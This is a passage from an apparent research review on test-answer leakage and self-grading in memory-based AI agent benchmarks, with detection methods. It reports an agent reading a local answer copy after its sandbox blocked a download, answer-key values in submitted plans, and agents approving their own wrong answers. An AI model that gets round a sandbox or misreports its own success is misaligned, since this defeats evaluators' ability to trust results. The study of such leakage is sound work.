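On an AMD chip, kernels written by GPT-4o with up to ten rounds of refinement used 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity on average. Access to the manuals raised this to 16.33%, a rival prompt optimiser raised it to 19.03%, and GEPA raised it to 30.52%. On 35 tasks for an Nvidia chip, the share of kernels that ran faster than the standard PyTorch version rose from almost none to over 20% as the search budget grew. Agrawal and colleagues call these results early. They cached the model's outputs, so the gains came from new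 prompts rather than lucky resampling of an old one.

The protocol suits its purpose because the output is a kernel, and a fast, correct kernel is useful however many attempts it took. The results don't measure how well GEPA would write kernels for tasks outside the set. A single prompt from the search reached 26.85% on the AMD tasks, but it was found by searching on those same tasks, so this score doesn't test transfer either.

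### How the same result becomes misleading

A search result can be fair on its own but misleading when compared with the score of an agent that had one attempt. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) compared three elaborate agents, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, with a simple baseline on HumanEval. The baseline reran GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, whenever its program failed the example tests in the problem description. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than this baseline. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more, and LATS over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues call retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy. This is too harsh for a programmer who has tests, but fair for a paper that claims to have found a better way to reason.

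The comparison also misleads if the verifier is the benchmark's hidden test. Example tests in a problem description are part of the task, but hidden tests exist to catch programs that pass the examples and are still wrong. An agent that retries against the hidden tests removes that check. It can be hard to tell which tests an agent used. Kapoor and colleagues describe LDB as working from the tests in the problem description, while *Automated Prompt Engineering for Cost-Effective Code Generation Using Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) reports that LDB used the dataset's ground-truth tests. The 2024 paper calls this impractical and unfair to other agents, and uses generated tests instead in its own comparison.

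An oracle ceiling doesn't need a realistic verifier because it is used for diagnosis, not to estimate performance in deployment. For Codex-S, the gap between 44.5% and 77.5% means that choosing better among samples could gain up to 33 points without changing the model. If the ceiling had been 46%, there would have been little reason to work on choosing, since the gain could be at most 1.5 points. The ceiling means little unless the researcher also reports the number of tries and the score of plain retries under the same oracle, because five different guesses on a five-option question always include the right answer.

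The oracle's role also affects what a memory result measures. Ouyang and colleagues gave ReasoningBank a simulated judge with perfect accuracy, which only labelled finished attempts, so the result was an upper bound on what the memory could gain from better self-grading. If the oracle also lets the agent retry each task, the score combines that benefit with the 40%-to-78.4% gain from retries, and the memory collects solutions that the agent would not have found in one attempt.

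## How test answers reach memory, and how to find out

A test answer can get into an agent's memory by accident. The general problem predates LLM agents. In *Leakage in data mining* (2012), Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues define leakage as information about the prediction target that should not be "legitimately available" to the model. They wrote after controversies over leaks in several public data-mining competitions, and their main remedy is a "learn-predict separation".

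*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) restates the definition of leakage in terms of time, as information that would not legitimately be available at the moment of prediction. The first three views differ on what else is legitimate, but under all of them the agent may not see the answer to a scored task until it has made its prediction.

The benchmark's reference answer to a scored task has leaked if changing it, while keeping the task's wording, its environment and the answers to all other tasks the same, would have changed the memory that the agent reads during that task. The answer has also leaked if this change would have made the program around the agent retry or stop at a different point.

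For the customer with bookings 12 and 17, the entry "For this customer, cancel booking 17" is a leak if someone wrote it from the answer key, because a different key would have produced a different entry. The rule about the cheapest fare, learned from another customer's case, doesn't leak this customer's answer, since it would be the same whatever the key contained for this customer. "Memory" here includes more than text. A count of how often an entry preceded a success can carry an answer, and so can an entry's existence.

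### Test items copied into the examples

The simplest kind of memory is a file of worked examples that the harness adds to every prompt. The official τ-bench code includes an agent that uses such a file for the airline tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used this agent when they ran nine models on nine benchmarks for a public leaderboard at Princeton. They had spent about $1,000 on these runs when a language model's automated analysis of the logs drew attention to the example file, which contained tasks from the test set. They discarded every result from that agent, and the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page records the removal on December 8, 2025.

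The leak was unintentional. The file came with the benchmark, so anyone who ran the official few-shot agent with it had the same leak, and readers could not detect it from the accuracy figures alone.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the leak made any accuracy measurement meaningless. This is right for the score on the full test set, but the runs may have been partly salvageable. If a researcher can identify the copied tasks and drop them from the score, the file becomes an ordinary set of training examples. The possible inflation also depends on how many tasks the file contains. If it held five of the 50 airline tasks and the agent would otherwise have solved half of them, copying could add at most two and a half tasks, or five percentage points. A public leaderboard still has good reason to discard the runs, because it compares agents on the same full set.

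Agents sometimes find answers without using a file. In eight cases in the same study, they came across answers online during the test. A memory that stored these answers would make them available to later runs.

### Answers added while tuning

EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark* has 54 questions about 12 real-world datasets, and an agent must attempt each question at least five times. In June 2026, the GitHub user Suraj-gameramp submitted a system that scored 83.87% with Claude Opus 4.7, in a pull request titled *SCRIBE (Actioneer)*. One agent writes a plan for each question, and a second agent reads the plan before it queries the data. The plans work as memory because they are stored and given to the second agent with the task.

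A maintainer of the benchmark read the prompts and found leaks affecting eight questions:

- Five plans contained values taken from the answer key. One gave the exact record ID that the question asked for, with a note that it matched the "gold" (reference) answer.
- Two plans settled an ambiguity in the key's favour. The question asked for an average rating without specifying whether to average over reviews or over businesses. The first method gives 3.547, which is the reference answer, and the second gives 3.497.
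- For one question, the sandbox blocked the agent from downloading a public dataset that contained the answers, so the agent read a copy left on the local disk.

Suraj-gameramp agreed and explained that the key's values came from hand-tuning on some of the plans. With new plans and new runs, the score was 71.99%.

The clean-up also tested whether two of the leaks had affected the results. One plan had used the correct answer as an example of the required format. Without the example, the agent still reached that answer in all five runs, so this leak had changed nothing. Another plan had stated in advance that the answer was 1/3. Without that hint, the agent computed a different value and failed in all five runs. Finding a leak therefore doesn't show how much it added to the score. A single question can add a lot, because the benchmark weights its 12 datasets equally. In a dataset with four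 questions, each one is worth about two points of the total.

The lower score was also contaminated. On June 17, the maintainer reported clear leaks in three questions, two of which the first review had missed, as well as three doubtful cases. The maintainer declined to publish the score. The fall of almost 12 points therefore doesn't measure the full inflation. Some of the fall may also be chance, since new runs would have given somewhat different results anyway.

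This was an extreme case of a very common practice, in which developers read an agent's failures on the test and adjust the system in response. They can do this without copying any answers. A developer who sees the agent marked wrong for answering 3.497 might add a rule to average over reviews, which looks like general advice. The thought experiment helps to classify the rule. If the developer would have written the opposite rule had the key contained 3.497, then the answer has reached the memory through the developer.

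*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of leakage in conventional machine learning, explains that this is a problem even on large test sets, because each decision based on the results passes some information from the test set into the system. One remedy it describes, the "reusable holdout", controls repeated access to the test set with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any result reveals about a single example. These methods add noise, so on a benchmark with 54 questions they would probably hide most real differences between agents. Keeping a second test set that the developers never see is more practical.

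Some leaderboards have rules against this kind of help. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* defines cheating to include giving an agent task-specific information, and announces an LLM judge that will read every passing trial. Such a judge should catch a record ID easily, but would have much more trouble with a rule about averages, which it might treat as a sensible choice of method.

### Verdicts that steer the program

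Test answers can influence memory without their text appearing in it. The ACE code in the ace-agent repository has an option called "no_ground_truth", which is off in the example configuration. According to Asgari and colleagues, turning it on removes the reference answer from the prompt of the Reflector, the component that draws lessons from an attempt. But the program still checks whether the attempt was correct and uses the result to decide what to do next.

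The verdict on whether an answer is correct affects the run even though the model never reads the reference answer, as with Reflexion's retries on HotpotQA. It can also shape the memory, for example if the program asks for lessons about mistakes only when the model has actually made one. Searching all the prompts for the reference answer would not reveal this influence.

This is leakage if the program branches before the scored answer is final, because the task's correct answer has then influenced the score on that task. If the program branches afterwards, it is learning from verdicts after prediction, as StreamBench's agents do. That is legitimate under the second view, but the result should then be grouped with the runs that use ground truth, not labelled "no ground truth". The remark by Asgari and colleagues is about the released code and doesn't show which published ACE scores, if any,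 depended on the branch.

A researcher can find such a path by reading the code, but the thought experiment also suggests a direct test. The researcher stores the model's replies so that an identical prompt always gets an identical reply, then runs the system twice, once with the real scorer and once with a scorer that returns random verdicts. If the system uses no ground truth, the two memories will be identical, so any difference means that the scorer influences the memory. In a stream that reveals verdicts on purpose, the researcher can instead change the verdict for a single task, and the two runs should not differ until after the agent has answered that task.

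The test has a blind spot for whatever happened before the run. Both runs of SCRIBE would have started from the same hand-tuned plans.

### Memory from the wrong moment

An agent can fairly use memory written from a whole stream of tasks to answer new tasks, but not to answer the tasks in that stream. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this problem with stored conversations in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*. One part of their benchmark simulates a year of someone's conversations, as an always-on wearable microphone would record them, and includes 1,717 questions, each tied to a moment in that year. In earlier benchmarks of this type, systems stored all the conversations before answering any questions, so they could use a conversation from November to answer a question about March.

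In the notation of the memory loop, the system answers question t with the final memory M_T when it should only have Mₜ. Their protocol prevents this:

1. The system receives the next stretch of conversation and updates its memory.
2. The researchers freeze the memory.
3. The system answers every question that belongs to this moment.
4. Only then does the next stretch arrive.

The wrong multiple-choice options also mention only events from before the question. Otherwise, an agent could rule out any option that mentioned something that hadn't happened yet.

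Zheng and colleagues measured how closely retrieving later entries was related to answering correctly. They used AUROC, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.64 for a system that simply retrieves stored text and 0.68 for A-Mem, which adds tags and links. This moderate correlation doesn't prove that the later entries supplied the answers, because topics that come up all year might be easier to answer questions about and also have more later entries. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether the later entries help or distract.

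A final memory can also lack information that the system had earlier. Mem0, a system that overwrites old entries, answered some questions correctly when they came up during the year but got them wrong at the end. The researchers then limited its search to entries created before each question and let it retrieve 100 entries instead of 20. It still answered only 34.91% of these questions correctly, probably because later updates had erased the information. Filtering a finished memory by date therefore doesn't recreate the memory as it was earlier in the year, so an auditor needs copies saved during the year.

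Something similar happens when researchers test a memory on the same tasks the agent used to write it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) freezes the memory for its main results, but then tests the agent on the same tasks. The agent has already explored each task once, so an airline agent, for example, would know on its second attempt that the customer has two bookings. Reusing the tasks isn't leakage in the strict sense if no ground truth entered the memory. A separate experiment in the paper uses different tasks for writing and testing, which better shows how the memory would do on new tasks.

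Memory carried from one repeat of an experiment to the next has the same effect as a second pass over the stream. Clearing the text entries may not be enough if the system also stores usage counters or a search index. Asgari and colleagues reset the memory for every repeat and also give each repeat different tasks. Zhu and colleagues keep memories separate between models and benchmarks as well. A researcher can check for carried-over memory by looking at the scores in run order. With a proper reset, there is no reason for the fifth repeat to do better than the first, so a steady rise in scores suggests that some stored information survived the reset. Carried-over memory also makes the error bars unreliable, because the repeats no longer vary only by chance.

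### Transfer within a template

WebArena's templates create a different problem that is easy to confuse with leakage. Suppose a benchmark generates five tasks from each template, and an agent without memory solves 40% of tasks. Suppose also that the agent always recognises a success, and that once it has solved one task from a template, its stored workflow solves all the later ones. The agent then fails the k-th task from a template only if it has also failed the previous k − 1, so its chance of success on the k-th task is 1 − 0.6ᵏ.

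| Position within the template | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1st | 40.0% |
| 2nd | 64.0% |
| 3rd | 78.4% |
| 4th | 87.0% |
| 5th | 92.2% |
| **Average over the stream** | **72.3%** |

The same agent still solves 40% of tasks from new templates. The first three rows match those for an agent that retries with an oracle, because each new task from a template is effectively another try at the same problem.

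Nothing has leaked by the definition above. If the template is "find the zip code of {place}", the five answers are different zip codes, and changing one of them in the answer key would not change the memory. The agent has learned a procedure and reused it, as memory is meant to allow. An airline whose customers keep asking for the same five things would get the full benefit. But it would be a mistake to report 72.3% as the success rate to expect on new kinds of task.

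This defence fails if tasks from the same template also share an answer. When two questions differ only in wording, a memory that contains the answer to the first also contains the answer to the second.

Wang and colleagues checked how much of AWM's gain on WebArena depended on tasks sharing templates. They picked one task at random from each template, 197 in all, and ran the online version of AWM on only these, so no workflow could come from another task with the same template. The baseline agent has no workflows and receives web pages in the same format. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

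| | All tasks | One task per template |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| AWM | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| Gain | 20.5 | 12.7 |

The gain of 12.7 points is almost three times its standard error, so AWM's workflows seem to help across templates. It is less clear how much more they help within templates. The gain is about eight points smaller in the second column, but the baseline's overall figure of 15.0% is suspicious because its scores on the five websites range from 14.8% to 25.5%, with an unweighted average of 19.3%. If the true overall figure was close to that average, AWM gained about 16 points on all tasks, and the difference between the columns could easily be chance.

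The agent also had less experience to learn from in the smaller set, which had 24 to 51 tasks per website. This probably mattered little, because most of the improvement on the full benchmark's map tasks came within about the first 40 tasks.

### Searching memory for the answer

The cheapest check is to search everything the agent reads for the reference answer. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested a more refined search by planting answers themselves. For each document that the agent read, they calculated the share of the question's words that it contained and the share of the words in the agent's final answer, and multiplied the two. The suspicion score is the highest product:

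coloc = max over documents s of r_q(s) × r_a(s)

When one document contained both the question's subject and its answer, this score separated planted answers from honest successes very well, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.97. The next test split the answer across two documents. One linked a film to a meaningless code, and the other linked that code to the name of the person the film was dedicated to. Both models still used the planted information, but the AUROC fell to 0.38 for one and 0.14 for the other. This is worse than guessing, because honest successes now tended to look more suspicious than planted ones.

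Memory can easily split an answer across entries. One might record that a customer's case is number 7, and another that case 7 required cancelling booking 17.

SCRIBE's second review shows other ways a search can fail. Before resubmitting, Suraj-gameramp had scanned all 270 runs for reference answers and record IDs and reported no hits. But the maintainer found a plan that listed the expected results, which a good search should have caught. Another plan no longer contained the ID but still included the statement that exactly one person qualified and was the answer. A string search also would not flag a rule about averaging over reviews.

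Searches also raise false alarms, because an answer like "yes" or "3" will appear somewhere in almost any memory. A match is a reason to read the entry and find out where it came from. Tracing its origin requires logs of how the memory was written, which SCRIBE's submission lacked. The submission included runs of the agent that read the plans but not of the one that wrote them, so the maintainer couldn't tell good planning from leaked answers. The maintainer suggested either including those logs or removing the plans from the opening prompt.

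### Swapping in a wrong answer

A search can show that an answer was in memory, but not that the agent used it. Luo and Peng tested use directly by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one. They ran 135 HotpotQA questions under three conditions:

1. The agent has only the normal documents.
2. One document also contains a sentence that states the correct answer.
3. The same sentence, in the same document, states a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

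If the agent benefits only from having an extra sentence on the topic, conditions 2 and 3 should give similar scores. If it copies the answer, its success should depend on which answer the sentence contains. The agents accessed the documents through four interfaces, one of which presented the documents as memory entries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all four interfaces.

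| Model | Normal documents | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added | Correct minus wrong (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 70.9 | 45.0 | 25.9 (19.6 to 32.4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 60.0 | 23.9 (18.0 to 30.2) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 19.1 (13.5 to 24.8) |

Success clearly followed the planted value. A leak inflates the score by 11 to 18 points, which is the difference between the first two columns of scores. The last column doesn't measure this inflation because it also includes the harm done by the wrong answer. With split answers, the difference between correct and wrong was smaller but still clear, at 11.8 and 14.6 points.

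The leak also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points with normal documents, but was 0.6 points behind, effectively tied, when the correct answers were added.

These are small models by current standards, and the answers were planted, so the figures don't show how common or how large real leaks are. The four interfaces also searched the same collection of documents, so "memory" here was a way of presenting text and not something an agent had written from experience. The method carries over to real memories all the same. For a suspicious entry such as "For this customer, cancel booking 17", a researcher would:

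1. restore the memory as it was just before the task;
2. make one copy that names booking 12 and another without the entry;
3. run the agent several times with each version, using the same scorer.

An agent that cancels whichever booking the memory entry names is copying from memory. If it looks up the fares and cancels booking 17 whichever one the entry names, it is checking what it remembers, and the leak has done little damage.

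The swap needs a specific value to replace, so it works for a booking number but not for a general rule or for verdicts that steer the program. It also doesn't show where a value came from, because an agent that copies a value from a legitimately revealed earlier case will react to the swap just as strongly as one that copies from the answer key. If the memory writer has already used the suspicious entry to write others, changing the original alone may have no effect.

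### Hiding entries from the same template

A researcher can measure how much a memory depends on near-copies by hiding, for each scored task, every entry written from another task with the same template. The drop in the success rate is the contribution of those entries. In the example with five tasks per template, the drop would be the whole difference between 72.3% and 40%.

Hiding entries makes the memory smaller, which might itself change performance, so a fair comparison also needs a run in which the researcher hides the same number of entries at random. AWM's version of the test uses one task per template, so no entries have to be hidden, but it changes which tasks are scored and gives the agent less experience.

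The test requires a record of which tasks each memory entry came from. ReasoningBank adds lessons without merging them, so keeping such a record would be easy. Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its whole memory after every question, so after a hundred rewrites it may be impossible to tell which tasks a sentence came from. For that kind of memory, the researcher has to rebuild the memory without the related tasks.

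A large drop doesn't prove leakage, because it includes legitimate transfer within the template. Leakage can also produce only a small drop, because a memory entry copied from the answer key helps with exactly one task and may have no template label.

### Scoring a frozen memory on other tasks

The most general check is to freeze the memory and score it on tasks that weren't used to write it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a careful version of this check. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, each of 30 task types has five tasks for training and two others for testing. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent trains on 200 tasks and is tested on 100 others.

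The agent takes the full test after every round of training, so memory from one test could contaminate the next. To prevent this, the system records test attempts in a separate log, which it never carries forward. The log cannot change the stored entries, the data used to retrieve them, their ratings or decisions about which to delete. If a system froze the text of the entries but let their ratings keep changing during the test, the ratings would contain the test results.

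This check catches copied answers that the other tests miss, because an answer to an old task rarely helps with a new one. It is much less useful for explaining why a memory fails to help. An agent that scores 72.3% on the stream and 40% on new templates may have learned from leaked answers or, as in the example above, from legitimate experience that was too narrow. Training and test tasks of the same type can also be very similar, as they are by design in ScienceWorld.

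Testing on separate tasks does not prevent a program from using the verdict on a test task to decide whether to retry it. The test tasks also stop being separate once developers look at the results after each round and use them to choose which version to report.

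## How much correct labels improve memory, and what self-grading costs

If memory written without labels worked as well as memory written with them, the choice among the four views would matter little. Researchers could keep the benchmark's answers out of the memory-writing process without hurting performance, and doing so would prevent most leaks. But if labels add ten points, a score obtained with them is weak evidence of how well an agent that will never have them would perform.

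The results so far are mixed. In GDPevo, memory written from reference answers beat memory written from the training questions alone by 2.6 to 12.0 points, depending on the model. But ten expert verdicts per world made no clear difference to ACE. The most informative comparisons keep the method fixed and change only the signal, and ACE has more of these than any other system.

### ACE's runs with and without labels

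Zhang and colleagues designed ACE, which appeared in October 2025, around a "playbook". This is a list of short entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often the entry proved helpful or harmful. One model plays three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt, and notes which entries helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the attempt and works out what went right or wrong, in up to five rounds.
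3. The Curator writes new entries from these reflections. Ordinary code then adds them to the playbook, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates.

The Reflector uses labels in the second step. On AppWorld, the labels are a correct program for the task and the unit test results. On question-answering tasks, the label is the correct answer. Without labels, the Reflector has only the attempt and whatever the environment returned.

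The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3.1, in percent. In FiNER, the model assigns one of 139 types to items in financial filings, and in Formula, it uses financial formulas to calculate a result. Each AppWorld figure is the average of four completion rates. In the online runs, the model answered each question before the memory was updated.

| | No memory | With labels | Without labels | Difference |
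|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE offline, AppWorld | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | +2.2 |
| ACE offline, FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | +7.2 |
| ACE offline, Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | +2.5 |
| ACE online, FiNER | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 | +9.4 |
| ACE online, Formula | 67.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 | −2.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet online, FiNER | 70.7 | 74.2 | 68.3 | +5.9 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet online, Formula | 67.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 | +7.0 |

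On AppWorld, ACE improved the score by 17.0 points with labels and 14.8 without them. On FiNER, the offline improvement fell from 7.6 points with labels to 0.4 without them, and online, the model did worse with memory written without labels than with no memory. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to execution feedback, which AppWorld provides and FiNER doesn't. The model can't learn from a financial filing that it has picked the wrong entity type.

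Formula fits this explanation less well. Its questions have no environment like AppWorld's, yet offline ACE gained 15.5 points without labels, compared with 18.0 with them. Perhaps the model can check a calculation by redoing it but can't work out a labelling convention it doesn't know. Results from other models make that doubtful, though. The next table shows how many points labels added to offline ACE.

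| Model | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +2.2 | +7.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +1.1 | +4.1 | +4.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (normal AppWorld test set only) | −1.1 | +2.8 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | not tested | +0.7 | not tested |

With GPT-5.1, labels mattered more on Formula than on FiNER, the reverse of the DeepSeek result. Their effect was consistently small only on AppWorld, which supports the point about execution feedback.

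None of these pairs has repeated runs or error bars. The Formula scores are all multiples of 0.5 points, which is consistent with a test set of 200 questions. If so, each score has a standard error of about three points, and the unlabelled online run's two-point lead is only four questions, too few to suggest that labels do harm. The evidence that labels help is stronger on FiNER, where they improved the score in all six pairs, across four models and two methods. The size of that benefit is uncertain, since the gains range from 0.7 to 9.4 points.

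How much an agent loses without labels also depends on the method. Without labels, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored below the plain model in all seven finance experiments, including those with the other three models, while online ACE scored above the plain model in six of the seven.

### What the labelled Reflector learns

ACE's Reflector can use a label to learn both whether an attempt failed and what the right answer was, so the 7.2-point drop on FiNER without labels combines the effects of losing both kinds of information. The paper doesn't include a comparison with only correct/incorrect verdicts, which would separate the two effects.

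Two further tests on FiNER suggest that the content of the labels mattered. In the first, Zhang and colleagues kept the labels and changed the model that acted as Reflector. The score was 76.6% with GPT-OSS-120B, 78.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 78.5% with GPT-5.1. Even the lowest of these scores was 5.5 points higher than DeepSeek's score without labels (71.1%).

In the second test, they told the Reflector to produce harmful advice at regular intervals. One harmful reflection in every five steps reduced the score only from 78.3% to 76.1%. When every reflection was harmful, the score fell to 66.7%, four points below the plain model. A playbook can evidently contain a good deal of bad advice and still help, if correct advice keeps being added. An unlabelled run may go wrong because it lacks correct advice about the filing types, even if few of its entries are harmful.

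The published comparisons would understate the value of labels if the unlabelled runs let correctness steer the program, as ACE's released code can.

### The same comparison in other hands

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) reports its own runs of ACE, with and without labels, and of a plain log, which appends a summary of each past attempt and contains no general lessons. Scores are percentages of tasks completed, usually averaged over two attempts per task.

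| Benchmark and model | No memory | ACE with labels | ACE without labels | Plain log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 76 | 65 | 73 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 57 | 52 | 59 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-mini | 14 | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 60 | 74 | 66 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 85 | 79 | 90 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 56 | 60 | 81 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 83 | 73 | 92 |

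Labels helped in four rows and hurt in three, with an average gain of 1.6 points, but the individual differences range from −14 to +11. Variation this large would hide a two-point effect like the one in the original AppWorld experiment. The plain log beat labelled ACE in six of the seven rows, so here the form of the memory mattered more than whether labels were used to write it.

*EATS* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that reads chest X-rays with the help of six specialised neural networks, whose reliability varies with the kind of case. The agent's memory records which networks it called on past cases and how useful each call was. Normally the agent's own model grades the calls on five criteria, such as whether the output was clinically relevant and whether it agreed with the final answer. In a variant, the grader also had the correct answer.

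On 2,500 six-option questions, the Qwen3-VL 32B agent scored 64.0% without memory, 65.2% with the self-graded memory and 65.1% with the ground-truth judge. Self-graded runs in three random orders had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so a label effect of one point should have been visible.

However, the design left little room for a large effect. The agent consults a past case only if its description is nearly identical to the current one, and only 33.1% of questions had such a case. If the whole gain of 1.2 points came from those questions, the gain on them was about 3.6 points. The memory also stores only grades for tools, not diagnoses. A tool's usefulness may be fairly easy to judge from the conversation, but the correct type of a number in a financial filing is not. Li and colleagues showed that labels can be unnecessary for one kind of memory, but their result shouldn't be extended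 to memories that store answers or domain rules.

### Failures that the agent stores as successes

The typical error in self-grading is accepting wrong answers. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* found that Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers to factual questions, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. In a later experiment with database queries, an agent approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its correct ones.

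A memory can pass such a mistake on:

1. The airline agent cancels booking 12, which the policy forbids. The tool confirms the cancellation, and the agent grades the attempt a success.
2. Another customer asks to cancel a booking on the cheapest fare. The agent finds the first case, marked as a success, and cancels again.
3. It grades this attempt a success too, and the memory now holds two bad precedents.

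The paper calculates how much influence wrong entries gain from inflated grades. An honest memory would score correct episodes 1 and wrong ones 0, whereas an inflated memory scores the wrong ones b. Suppose the chance of retrieving an entry with score Q is proportional to exp(Q/T), where a smaller T means a stronger preference for high scores. With W wrong entries and R correct ones, inflation multiplies the wrong entries' share of retrievals by

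A = exp(b/T) × (W + R × exp(1/T)) / (W × exp(b/T) + R × exp(1/T)).

If a memory holds 20 wrong and 80 correct entries and T = 1, the wrong entries receive 20 / (20 + 80 × 2.718) = 8.4% of retrievals when all labels are correct. If the agent grades every wrong entry as a full success, b is 1 and the wrong entries receive 20%, so A is about 2.4.

Many systems retrieve entries by task similarity alone, in which case A is 1. Inflated grades can still do harm if the agent sees them and relies more on entries marked as successes. If it follows 60% of those and 30% of entries marked as failures, it is twice as likely to follow a failure marked as a success as one marked correctly.

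### Correcting the grades on BIRD

The paper tested this second route on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieves the four most similar past episodes with their grades, plans and writes a query, grades it, and stores the result. It never sees the reference query.

A correction method called LUCID changes a stored grade from success to failure if the query shows one of three warning signs:

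- It fails, times out or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing, or only empty values, for a question that expects an answer.
- It searches for a name or other text that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another case.

LUCID flags episodes but doesn't rewrite the query or give the agent another attempt. About 90% of the episodes it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all episodes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two question orders.

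| | First order | Second order | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Self-graded memory with corrected grades | 55.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 |

Self-graded memory scored 1.6 points higher than no memory, even though the agent approved three quarters of its wrong queries. Correcting the grades added 2.9 points on average, with 95% intervals of 0.2 to 3.6 points in the first order and 2.1 to 5.6 in the second. Because the two agents differed only in the stored grades, this is good evidence that recording wrong queries as successes makes a memory less useful, although two orders are too few to measure the loss precisely.

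No run on BIRD used the true grades, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy perfect labels would have added. The paper's only oracle result is for the factual questions, and it measures how well the stored scores correlate with the truth. Correcting the memory with the true answers raised that correlation from 0.22 to 0.97. Using a verifier that looked up outside evidence instead raised it to 0.81, and using GPT-5.4 as a second judge raised it only to 0.32. A better correlation should lead to better answers, but the paper didn't test by how much.

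### Why a second judge may not help

The second judge did poorly because it tended to make the same mistakes as the first. The paper formalizes this condition. Let U be the true value of an episode, r the agent's grade and V the verifier's score, so that the agent's error is b = r − U and the verifier's error is ν = V − U. A useful verifier needs a high correlation between V and U and a near-zero correlation between ν and b.

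| Verifier | Correlation of its score with truth | Correlation of its error with the agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lookup | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Same model, answering repeatedly | 0.10 | −0.03 |

The last row shows that independence alone isn't enough, because repeated answers shared hardly any of the original grader's errors but were almost unrelated to the truth.

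The paper calls error independence a necessary condition, but its proof supports a weaker one, that the verifier doesn't fully repeat the agent's error. The proof writes the verifier's error as βb + η, where b is the agent's error, β is how strongly the verifier repeats it, and η is unrelated to it. Moving the stored grades towards the verifier's scores can reduce the variation in the error when β is below 1, but not otherwise, and the benefit grows as β approaches zero. A verifier that repeats some of the agent's errors may therefore still be useful.

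For an airline, this favours a check against the booking records, as in SelfSuite, over a second model that rereads only the conversation.

### Does the inflation keep growing?

The paper also models the memory over time. Let p be the fraction of approved entries that are wrong. The agent's error rate is e(p) = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is the rate with clean memory and κ measures how much bad entries raise it. If the grader approves a fraction ℓ of wrong attempts and s of correct ones, the wrong fraction among newly approved entries is

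q(p) = e(p) × ℓ / (e(p) × ℓ + (1 − e(p)) × s).

On BIRD, the measured values were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With these values, the formula predicts that 28% of the approved entries would be wrong if memory were clean. Putting 28% back into the formula gives 39%, then 43%, and further repetition converges to about 45%. The observed figure was 42%, which the paper takes as confirmation that the errors compound.

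That match is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same grader had judged those attempts with the same leniency, the wrong fraction among the approved ones would have been

0.476 × 0.76 / (0.476 × 0.76 + 0.524 × 0.90) = 43%.

A lenient grader would thus produce about the same contamination without any feedback from memory. The estimate of κ is also open to doubt, because questions whose nearest neighbours the agent got wrong are likely to be hard themselves, and the check for this used only BIRD's three broad difficulty levels. The gain from corrected grades doesn't depend on this model and remains the paper's best evidence that inflation affects behaviour.

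### When correct solutions still produce bad memory

Perfect labels would remove false successes, but the model would still have to write useful lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested this step with ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second.

They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave it the correct solution to each. In one condition, the model wrote its lessons from all the solutions together. In the other, it updated its memory after each puzzle. They then tested it on the same 19 puzzles and repeated the process for several rounds. Memory written from the full set kept the score at 100%, even after 50 rounds. With updates after each puzzle, the score had fallen to 52.6% by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but in the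 body of the paper 54% is the accuracy.)

The starting score of 100% exaggerates the fall, because the researchers selected puzzles that the model had already solved. A larger test with ten runs gives a better measure. It used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, though not on every attempt.

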